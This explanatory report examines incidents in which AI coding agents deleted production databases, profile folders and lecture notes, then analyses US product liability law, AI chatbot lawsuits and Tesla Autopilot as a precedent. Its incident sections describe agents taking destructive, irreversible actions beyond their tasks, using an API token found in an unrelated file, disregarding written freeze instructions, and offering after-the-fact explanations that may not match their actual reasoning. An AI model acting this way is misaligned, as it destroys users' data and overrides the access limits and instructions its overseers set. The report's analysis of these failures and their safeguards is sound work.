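PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds. The next day, the company's founder described the incident (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

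Crane had not given the agent access to Railway for this task. The agent found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete databases.

Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower types that a customer could have chosen. But he concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. A customer who has to pick the safer option from a confusing screen will often miss it, so Railway's correction helps its case only a little.

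Railway also had a safeguard that did not apply to the agent. It gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but it deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the same request through the API.

The backups were deleted along with the database. Crane found a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

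Crane wrote all this before Railway recovered the data. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the database, apparently in full. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, puts the recovery two days after the deletion. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to its API and to the deletion of backups.

Crane also blames Cursor, which advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems but did not stop this one. The complaint about the marketing seems fair, although Cursor said only that the guardrails "can" stop such commands, not that they always will.

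The evidence that the agent knowingly broke its rules is weaker. Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply, which listed the rules it had violated. The main rule it quoted forbids irreversible Git commands, and deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command. Any sensible engineer would have understood the rule's purpose, but a rule written about one tool is a poor safeguard for another. The model also generated the reply after the deletion, so it may not describe how the agent chose the command. The most plausible statement in the reply is that the agent guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

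### Two deletions on Windows computers

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* recounts an August 2026 Reddit post by a developer who had asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a computer. The agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong folder and tried to remove it with "rm -rf", a command that deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation or using the recycle bin. This deleted the developer's Windows profile folder, where people normally keep their documents, pictures and settings.

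The error seems to have come from how the agent wrote file paths. It was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where paths on the C: drive begin with "/c/", and it apparently mistook the real profile for a temporary copy. The developer wrote that Claude had deleted the "entire drive", but the command named only the profile folder. This was still serious, because the task was meant to protect those files.

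The second case, from September, was larger. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the developer had told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original".

Cross attributes the loss to a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder point to another. If a test copy contains a junction to the original project, the original files appear inside the copy, and a command that empties the copy may delete them too. The command reportedly also destroyed the local Git history. Git normally keeps that history inside the project folder, so a programmer who relies on it as a backup can lose the work and the backup at once.

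The evidence for both cases is thin. The September developer has deleted the Reddit post, and Cross notes that nobody has independently verified the account. The exact figures suggest that the developer had a log, but they are also easy to invent. Still, the technical explanations are plausible, because people deleted the wrong folder through a mistaken path or a forgotten link long before AI agents existed.

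### A law professor's lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude reporting that it had deleted his current syllabus and his 2023 notes on constitutional law. Claude had found one incorrect page reference but had not made the edits he wanted, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026).

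Baude's request was specific, though vague requests could explain some other deletions. *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), reports that when people on social media asked Baude what he had told Claude to do, he replied that he had only asked it to update page numbers in old class notes.

Baude recovered everything through Dropbox. Without it, he would have lost a year of teaching material. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* describes his post as a public service announcement about using AI for mundane tasks.

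Baude's account is stronger evidence than an anonymous Reddit post, because he gave his name and published a screenshot of Claude's message. But the message does not explain why Claude deleted anything, and Cross notes that neither the model nor the interface is publicly known. Baude may have turned off the permission prompts or used a product that did not show them by default.

Given Anthropic's marketing, Baude's lunch break seems reasonable. When the company merged its task-running agent with its ordinary chatbot, it told customers to "hand over the task" and promised them "the final say" (Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*). Whichever product he used, Baude had no say in the deletion and could only decide afterwards how to get his files back.

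### Why the mistakes were so costly

In three of the five cases, the agent apparently misidentified what it was deleting. It mistook a live database for part of a test system, a profile folder for a temporary backup, and original files for a copy. People make the same mistakes, and future agents will probably still make some of them. The damage from such a mistake depends on what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions.

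All five agents could delete far more than their tasks required. Baude's request about page numbers required permission to edit one set of notes, not to delete a syllabus. PocketOS's token was for managing web addresses. Replit's product itself gave the agent excess access, because every test ran on the live records.

Several users tried to limit their agents with written instructions. Lemkin repeated his freeze instruction in capital letters, Crane's project had written safety rules, and the September developer put the original files off limits. Crane now rightly calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". A more obedient model would have helped in Lemkin's case but might not have saved the September files. If a junction makes the originals look like part of the copy, an agent can delete them while following the instruction as it understands it.

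The incidents also show that a backup needs to be somewhere that the command deleting the original cannot reach. Baude's Dropbox copies and Railway's off-site copies survived. Railway's ordinary backups and the September developer's Git history were stored with the originals, so they were useless. A household has the same problem if it copies its photographs into a "Backup" folder on the same disk and its agent can open both folders.

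Watching the agent would have helped PocketOS little, because nine seconds is hardly enough time to read and understand a command. The September deletion lasted long enough for someone watching to interrupt it, but at 470 files a second, they would still have lost several thousand files if they had stopped it after ten seconds.

### Defaults, settings and terms

The table lists the clauses that probably applied. Nobody has reported which contract any of these users had accepted, so the table uses each provider's standard terms and, for the three Claude users, the standard terms for personal plans.

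| Incident | Who confirmed it | Autonomy setting | Recovery | Main clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Replit's chief executive | Agent could change live data; no planning-only mode | Yes, by rollback | User responsible for the output, in the terms Treude read in February 2026 |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway, for the command, the token and the recovery | Unknown | Yes, from Railway's backups | Anysphere's clause 1.4, or 1.7 if commands ran without review |
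| Windows profile, August 2026 | Only the user | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic's clause on "all Actions" |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Only the user | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic's clause on "all Actions" |
| Baude, November 2026 | The user, with a screenshot | Unknown | Yes, through Dropbox | Anthropic's clause on "all Actions" |

Replit's case is the clearest example of a default that allowed the loss. Replit had not yet built the safeguard Lemkin needed, so he could not have switched it off. He could perhaps have asked how the databases worked before putting real records into one, but Replit sold the product to people who could not program, and they were unlikely to think to ask.

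Both Crane and Railway contributed to PocketOS's data loss. Crane left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read and had no recent backup outside Railway, and a careful engineer would have avoided both. But Railway's setup process steered customers towards the powerful token, and its API carried out deletions without a delay. If Crane also let Cursor run commands without approval, clause 1.7 of the contract explicitly makes PocketOS responsible for data loss.

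No firm judgement about who was at fault is possible in the three Claude cases, because the autonomy setting is unknown. News reports rarely include this setting, though it would often be more informative than the agent's apology.

Anthropic's liability cap would have left Baude with very little compensation if he had lost his notes for good. But the companies that responded publicly to the other incidents did more than their terms seem to require. Masad offered a refund and changed the product, and Railway restored the data and changed its API. Both companies' chief executives also wrote that such a deletion should not be possible. Those statements are hard to reconcile with contracts that hold the customer responsible for the results of an agent's work. If a company believes its product should never do this, it can hardly have expected customers to guard against it.

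### How often agents delete data

These five cases cannot show how often agents delete things they shouldn't, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended well. People rarely post about an agent tidying a folder without losing any files. Five incidents in a million sessions would mean a thousand times more risk to an ordinary user than five in a billion.

Public lists of incidents do not show how often AI agents delete files and databases. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page includes the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, with three reports. The database accepts reports from the public, so it depends on someone noticing an incident and submitting it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* comes closest to a systematic count, with 290 reports, but it does not give the number of tasks that went well.

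Publicity also depends on who the victim is and how good the story is. Lemkin and Baude were already well known in their fields, and many of the headlines quote the agent's apology. Crane mentions a Cursor user who asked for help finding duplicate articles and watched the agent delete a dissertation, the operating system and personal data. That case attracted much less attention than Baude's, though the loss was probably worse, since Baude got all his files back.

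Four of the five agents used a Claude model. This is weak evidence that Claude is more dangerous than its competitors, because Claude is very popular with programmers, and a popular agent can cause more accidents even if it is safer per task. A fair comparison would need the number of sessions for each product and some measure of how risky the tasks were.

Press reports can also get basic facts wrong. Mallett describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but Anthropic only supplied the model. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the PocketOS deletion to Friday, 25 April, but that day was a Saturday. Neither error changes what happened to the database, but the first could mislead readers about whose terms applied.

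Providers know how many sessions their agents run and could count how often users ask for their files back after a deletion. The count would miss users who gave up or restored the files themselves, and it would include some who had changed their minds about the deletion. But it would still give customers a rough idea of the risk when they choose an autonomy setting, which news stories cannot do.

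## Foreseeable use and misuse in US product liability

Contracts only partly determine who pays when an AI product causes a loss. Under American product liability law, people can sue a manufacturer over a defective product without relying on a contractual promise, even if they never accepted the terms of service. Manufacturers often respond that the customer used the product in a way they had not allowed, but this defence is weaker than a reader of the terms might expect. Liability depends mainly on whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the use and whether a reasonable design change would have prevented the harm.

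US product liability law is mostly state law and varies between states. Lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement does not bind courts, but many have adopted parts of it.

### Defective designs and inadequate warnings

Section 2 of the Restatement covers defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own design, as when one car is missing a bolt. Manufacturing defects rarely matter for software because every customer gets the same program, so disputes about AI products concern design and warnings.

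Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe". Section 2(c) applies a similar test to instructions and warnings. Both tests depend on which risks were foreseeable, regardless of which uses the maker permitted.

Courts use a risk-utility test to decide whether an alternative design was reasonable. The person suing normally has to propose a specific change and show that it was practical. The jury then weighs the likelihood and severity of the harm against the cost of the change and its effect on the product's usefulness. A two-dollar guard that keeps fingers away from a saw blade probably passes, but a guard that stops the saw from cutting most kinds of wood does not.

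According to the Restatement's comments, a jury may also consider what consumers expected, including expectations that the maker's marketing created. A company that advertises an agent for tidying folders will therefore struggle to argue that it never expected customers to give the agent access to their folders.

California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff there can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A plaintiff can also win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many of the lawsuits against AI companies are in California.

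### Why a warning does not excuse an unsafe design

Under the 1965 Restatement, a seller who gave a warning could assume that customers would read and follow it, and a product that was safe if they did was not defective. The American Law Institute abandoned that rule in its 1998 Restatement. Under comment l to section 2, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. The comment explains that a warning may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or have little motivation to follow it.

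The comment gives the example of a worker who slips from the back step of a garbage truck and catches a foot in the compactor. Large red letters on the truck told workers to keep their hands and feet away. The worker can still argue that the truck needed a guard, because a warning can't protect someone who slips.

The Supreme Court of Texas followed this reasoning in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded. The tyre's label forbade that combination and showed a worker being thrown into the air. A divided court still upheld the jury's award of compensation because there was evidence that competitors already used a safer tyre design.

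A sentence in an AI company's terms of service is a much weaker warning than that label. The mechanic had the label in front of him as he worked, whereas a user may have accepted the terms months before an agent does any damage. Permission prompts appear at the right time, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw in them. Such evidence would help a plaintiff show that a warning left much of the risk in place.

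Warnings still matter when no reasonable design would remove the danger, as with a kitchen knife, which has to be sharp. But makers don't have to warn about obvious dangers, such as the risk of being cut by a knife.

### When misuse defeats a claim and when it reduces the damages

A maker has a complete defence if the misuse was so unusual or unreasonable that the maker did not have to design against it. The Restatement's example is a college student who climbs the back of an oak chair to reach a bookshelf and falls when the top bar breaks. A stronger chair would have prevented the fall, but the maker did not have to design the chair for climbing.

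Misuse can also defeat a claim by breaking the chain of causation. If another person's unforeseeable act was enough by itself to cause the injury, courts may treat that act as the only legal cause, even if the product was defective.

If the misuse was foreseeable and the design was defective, the user's carelessness usually only reduces the damages. If a jury puts the loss at $100,000 and finds the user 30% responsible, the maker pays $70,000. If the user was 60% responsible, the maker pays $40,000 in California but nothing in Georgia, which bars recovery once the plaintiff's share reaches 50%. In negligence cases, Maryland and a few other states still deny damages to any plaintiff whose carelessness contributed to the harm.

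Breaking the terms of service can therefore be relevant without deciding the case. A jury might well find that a user who ignored a clear instruction was careless, and reduce the award. But under section 18 of the Restatement, a disclaimer or waiver does not bar or reduce a valid product liability claim for harm to a person. A maker cannot use a $100 liability cap against a customer hospitalized by its defective product. Section 18 does not give claims for property damage the same protection.

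### Snapchat's speed filter

Two lawsuits about the photo-sharing app Snapchat involved its speed filter, which printed the user's current speed on a photo or video. The app's maker had warned users not to use the filter while driving.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, arose from a Wisconsin crash that killed a 17-year-old driver and his two passengers. The car reached 123 miles an hour, and one of the passengers opened Snapchat's speed filter shortly before the crash. Snapchat gave users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and many users suspected that reaching 100 miles an hour would earn one. The passengers' parents alleged that Snap knew about this suspicion from news articles, a petition, at least three accidents and an earlier lawsuit. Snap had not disabled the filter at dangerous speeds.

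A trial judge had dismissed the case under Section 230, the federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. The Ninth Circuit reversed because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, and Snap could have met its duty to make the app reasonably safe without changing anything that users posted. The court said that duty covers reasonable misuses as well as proper uses, but it did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash.

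Section 230 would probably protect the maker of an agent that deletes files even less, because the maker's own software generates the command and no other person has published anything.

*Maynard v. Snapchat* (Supreme Court of Georgia, 2022) dealt more directly with misuse. Christal McGee hit Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles an hour and severely injured him. According to the complaint, she had told her passengers she was trying to reach 100 miles an hour so she could post it on Snapchat. Snap's terms prohibited using the app for "any illegal or unauthorized purpose", and a pop-up warning read, "Please, DO NOT Snap and drive." Snap had a good argument that McGee had broken the contract, ignored the warning and committed a crime.

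The trial judge accepted that argument and held that McGee's breach of the terms and disregard of the warning had broken the chain of causation. An appeals court also sided with Snap, reasoning that makers need not design against intentional misuse by someone other than the injured person. The Supreme Court of Georgia disagreed, holding that a maker must use reasonable care to reduce foreseeable risks, with no blanket exception for intentional or wrongful misuse. That duty could protect Maynard, as another driver, even though he had never accepted Snap's terms.

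The judges listed Snap's warning not to use the app while driving among the allegations suggesting that Snap could foresee such a crash. A company that forbids a use has usually thought about it, so it can hardly call that use unforeseeable.

The court assumed the allegations were true, as courts do at that early stage, and sent the question of causation back to the lower court. Neither decision established that Snap was liable. Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, thought the parents in *Lemmon* would probably lose in the end (Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit’s Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat’s Speed Filter*).

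Two judges in Georgia dissented. Justice Bethel argued that a maker should have a duty to anticipate only lawful uses of a lawful product, not the many ways people might use it to commit crimes. Justice Warren agreed with the result but worried about the cost of defending such cases. A maker with a strong argument on causation may still have to pay for years of evidence-gathering before it wins.

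In *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, Goldman predicted a "looming tsunami of litigation" and argued that the ruling left all internet services uncertain about their liability when criminals misuse them. The concern is reasonable, because almost any communication tool will help some criminals.

Other courts have rejected such claims. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using the video-calling app FaceTime crashed into a family's car. The family argued that Apple should have made the phone lock itself in moving cars. The California court rejected the claim, partly because Apple had done nothing to induce the reckless driving. The Georgia judges considered the case different from theirs because Snap had allegedly encouraged people to speed. Another court held that a fertiliser maker had no duty to make its product harder to turn into a bomb, because it was not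 foreseeable that terrorists would alter it.

Davis and Chouinard's distinction between allowing and encouraging a use therefore matters somewhat in law. A phone allows a driver to make a video call, but Snapchat's speed filter and unexplained rewards allegedly encouraged drivers to speed. An agent whose maker turns on automatic approval by default, or keeps suggesting it on screen, is closer to the speed filter than to the phone.

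### Whether software is a product

A claim under section 2 requires a product, which the Restatement defines mainly as tangible personal property. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas and information as products, so a reader who follows bad advice in a book can't normally sue the publisher for a design defect. If a court treats an AI system as a service, or its output as information, the claim may fail before a jury considers alternative designs.

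*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test of product liability for chatbots. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that Character argued its chatbot was software and not a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected that argument at the preliminary stage.

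The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about design choices, such as the failure to check users' ages or let users exclude indecent content, but not for her claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

Character could fairly reply that a chatbot's design is hard to separate from the ideas it expresses, because a chatbot harms people mostly through what it writes. Garcia answered that the harmful conversations were possible only because of how Character had designed the app. The two are easier to separate when an agent deletes a folder, because the deletion is not an idea.

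Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like Garcia's might be "false hope". Garcia agreed to settle with Character and its co-defendant Google in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view of Florida law, unreviewed by an appeals court.

In 2023 a state judge in Los Angeles held that social media platforms were not products but allowed users' negligence claims to continue. A plaintiff who fails to show that software is a product can therefore still try to prove that the company designed it carelessly. A federal judge in California, dealing with similar lawsuits, instead considered the platforms' features one at a time and treated several as products.

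### The terms-of-use defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They blame "deliberate design choices" that OpenAI made when it released GPT-4o, according to International Business Times UK's *Adam Raine*. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that one of their claims uses California's consumer-expectation test, under which they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

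In November 2025 OpenAI replied that Adam had misused the product. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards or using it for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, the company said it wanted the court to have "the full picture", including facts about his mental health and circumstances that it thought the complaint had left out.

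Carrier Management (2025) reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". According to Gizmodo, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to confide in it and told him that he did not owe his family his survival. A jury that believes this could conclude that the product contributed to the forbidden use.

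The rule against self-harm is a poor basis for arguing that the use was unforeseeable. OpenAI wrote the rule and trained ChatGPT to suggest sources of help, so it knew that some users would talk about suicide. The parental permission requirement has a similar weakness, because a company that requires a parent's consent but doesn't check for it can expect some teenagers to use the product without it. In California, people can also generally cancel contracts they made as minors.

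OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger. Suicide often has several causes, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for it. ChatGPT's repeated suggestions to seek help are also evidence of an effort to protect him. But the family can reply that a suggestion is a kind of warning, and that a system able to recognise a crisis 100 times could also have ended the conversation or alerted somebody.

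After the Raine family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress. Courts often bar plaintiffs from using later safety improvements as evidence of fault, so that companies are not discouraged from making them. However, California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict liability, where the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. The Raines may therefore be able to use the new controls to show that a safer design was practical.

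The case is now part of a larger proceeding. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI to be coordinated, over one plaintiffs' lawyer's objections, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 lawsuits and adds that the judge paused them until a trial judge took over. The cases concern GPT-4o and will proceed together in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some plaintiffs. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on the terms-of-use defence.

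On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and five private complaints also drew attention that week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case because it could not have known what he planned. This argument relies on foreseeability rather than on OpenAI's terms, so it fits the doctrine better, but its success will depend on what the gunman typed.

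### The photo folder as a design claim

The owner of the lost photographs has a simpler argument about misuse than the Raines do, because she used the product to tidy a folder, an intended use that the maker advertised. The maker would reply that she turned off the permission prompts, but it built the switch that let her do so, and Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show how readily people use such a switch.

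Her alternative design could have the agent move files to the recycle bin, which Windows has had since 1995, and require a separate confirmation before permanently deleting anything. This is a better proposal than making the prompts compulsory, because the maker could show that compulsory prompts would slow everyone down and that many users would approve the deletion anyway.

Suppose the agent has a million customers, and each year one in 10,000 loses files worth $2,000 to them. The annual loss is $200,000. If compulsory prompts take each customer ten minutes a year, and their time is worth $15 an hour, the prompts cost $2.5 million a year, far more than the losses they could prevent. Making the agent use the recycle bin might take the maker's engineers a few weeks, and deleted files would take up some disk space until customers emptied the bin. On these rough figures, only the recycle bin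 is a reasonable alternative.

Juries seldom make such calculations, and the Supreme Court of Georgia has given that state's juries a long list of factors to consider. They include the user's ability to avoid the danger, the effectiveness of warnings, and whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or insurance. The owner's ability to make a backup favors the maker. The other two factors probably favor the owner, since the warning was one line long and the maker could spread occasional losses across a million subscriptions.

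She could also claim that the warning was inadequate because it omitted the risk that the agent might permanently delete files. But she would normally have to show that a better warning would have changed what she did. The research on permission prompts makes that harder to believe, but it supports her claim that the maker should not have relied on a warning at all.

The maker would still argue that she was partly to blame, and a jury might agree. If the jury assigned her 40% of the fault, she would be awarded $1,200 for a $2,000 loss. But she would first have to overcome the economic loss rule.

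### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, a person who has lost only money because a product failed usually has to rely on contract law. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to ships' turbines that had damaged only themselves. The court reasoned that the buyers could have negotiated a better warranty, and that without the rule, product liability would displace contract law. Most states have a similar rule for ordinary products, though its scope varies.

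The rule does not cover injuries to people or damage to property other than the defective product. If a faulty toaster burns itself out, the buyer has a contract claim for the toaster, but if it burns down the kitchen, the buyer can also bring a product liability claim. For the owner of the photographs, the question is whether her files count as part of the product or as other property.

She has a good argument that the photographs, like the kitchen, are separate from the product. They existed before she installed the agent, and the maker did not supply them. Section 21 of the Restatement covers harm to the plaintiff's property "other than the defective product itself", and does not limit that property to physical objects.

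The maker could cite *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), in which a pharmacy lost data when its computer system failed. A federal appeals court applying Missouri law treated this as a commercial loss, which the pharmacy could seek to recover only under its contract. The maker could also argue that deleting a file damages no physical object, since the disk still works. Some courts have accepted a version of that argument in insurance cases, but the policies in those cases covered only "tangible property".

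*Rockport* seems importantly different from the photo case. The pharmacy bought the system to keep its records, so the lost data was close to the subject of the contract, whereas the agent's owner bought the agent to organise her photographs, not to store them. A court could still decide that a risk so closely connected with that job belongs in the contract. The result would probably vary by state.

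If the loss counts as damage to property, she still has to prove its value. Family photographs have almost no market value, and courts usually refuse to compensate for sentimental value. Texas has made an exception for heirlooms whose value is mainly sentimental since its Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Frontier Theatres* (1963). In most other states, she might recover little more than the cost of trying to restore the files.

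The maker could also rely on the $100 cap in its terms, because section 18 would not protect a claim for lost property. Her best argument would then be that the cap is too unfair to enforce. The cap does not bind her brother, but he would still face the economic loss rule.

A business whose AI agent wipes a customer database faces a similar difficulty. The cost of restoring the records might count as property damage, but lost sales are a standard example of economic loss. A court is also likely to expect a business to have protected itself by contract.

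### AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI "autonomously" caused the harm. The maker of the folder-tidying agent therefore could not escape liability by pointing out that nobody at the company chose to delete the photographs.

AB 316 preserves the ordinary defences, including arguments that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another person was partly at fault, so the maker could still rely on the disabled prompts and the missing backup. The law does not create a new right to sue or change the economic loss rule.

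AB 316 covers people who use AI as well as those who develop it, so it can work against customers. If the owner's brother sued her for giving the agent access to the folder, she could not argue in her defense that the agent had acted on its own. He would still have to prove that she had been careless.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would classify AI systems as products, which would settle a question that the judge in *Garcia* answered only provisionally. It would also allow people to sue AI developers in federal court over unreasonable designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects.

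The bill treats misuse much as the Restatement does. Developers would be responsible for foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. A company that deploys someone else's AI system could become liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use. This is fair to a developer whose customer deliberately removed the safeguards, but it would also give developers a reason to describe the intended use as narrowly as possible.

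The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive people's rights under it or unreasonably limit liability, and it defines harm to include property damage and financial injury. Both provisions could help the owner of the photographs more than any change to the test for defective design, because her design claim is her strongest and her main obstacles are the liability cap and the economic loss rule.

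Supporters argue that developers will invest more in safety if they have to pay for the harm their products cause. Opponents worry about the cost of lawsuits, especially for small developers who can't afford to defend against even a weak claim. The bill would probably produce many disputes about which alternative designs were practical, because AI products change every few months and a safeguard that is routine by trial may not have existed when the harm occurred.

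Congress had not passed the AI LEAD Act by early December 2026. Unless it does so before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

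## Driver assistance as an earlier test of the same problem

American courts have little experience with AI agents whose users stopped checking them, but they have spent years hearing cases about cars that steer and brake while the driver is supposed to supervise. The best-documented example is Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla required drivers to pay constant attention, but the system's name suggested they didn't need to, and its controls let them look away.

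Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Engineers class such systems as Level 2, or partial automation, which means the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment.

### Limits in the manual but not in the software

According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot was designed for limited-access highways without cross traffic, and not for city streets, sharp curves or bad weather with poor visibility. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend but not order changes, found that the software did not enforce the limit on road type. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor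 Semitrailer* (2020) explains that drivers could use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

The software was also more lenient than the manual about drivers taking their hands off the wheel. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on it "at all times", and the car checked by sensing the force they applied to the wheel. But in early 2019, a driver travelling at 69 miles an hour could let go for about 25 seconds, or nearly half a mile, before the first alert.

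In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, according to Consumer Reports. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads like this one, which had occasional intersections, but its software allowed automated steering there at up to 90 miles an hour, as PropertyCasualty360's *Tesla automation faulted by NTSB* (2017) reports.

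After that crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards restricting these systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked for better ways to detect inattentive drivers. The other five replied, but Tesla did not officially respond. In a later investigation, Tesla argued that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe even on undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive.

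AI companies make much the same argument when they say that users choose the task and know the stakes. The argument has some merit, since a driver can see whether a road is straight and empty. But Tesla relied on drivers' attention for safety, and the NTSB notes that people are poor at monitoring automation. In March 2018, Autopilot steered a car into a barrier in Mountain View, California, while the driver was probably distracted by a phone game. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* concludes that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver had "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness".

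A year later, a crash in Delray Beach, Florida, closely resembled the one in Williston. A man was driving to work on a road he used daily, which had 34 side roads and driveways along five miles. He turned on Autosteer about ten seconds before a truck crossed in front of him, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds before the crash. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died. His wife said he was vigilant when she had seen him use Autopilot.

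The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. It listed Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot worked as a contributing factor. A limit might well have saved the car driver, because a driver can hardly let go of the wheel for eight seconds without Autosteer.

The NTSB also blamed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that can order recalls. NHTSA had refused to develop a way to verify that carmakers enforced such limits, preferring to act if it found a defect.

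### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA closed its first Autopilot inquiry without identifying a defect trend, though it noted that it had not found Autopilot to be free of defects. In August 2021 it opened another inquiry, into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot.

NHTSA had reviewed 956 Tesla crashes by the time it closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024. The agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of them for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in front of it that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Thirteen of these collisions were fatal, killing 14 people. In another 145 crashes, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer.

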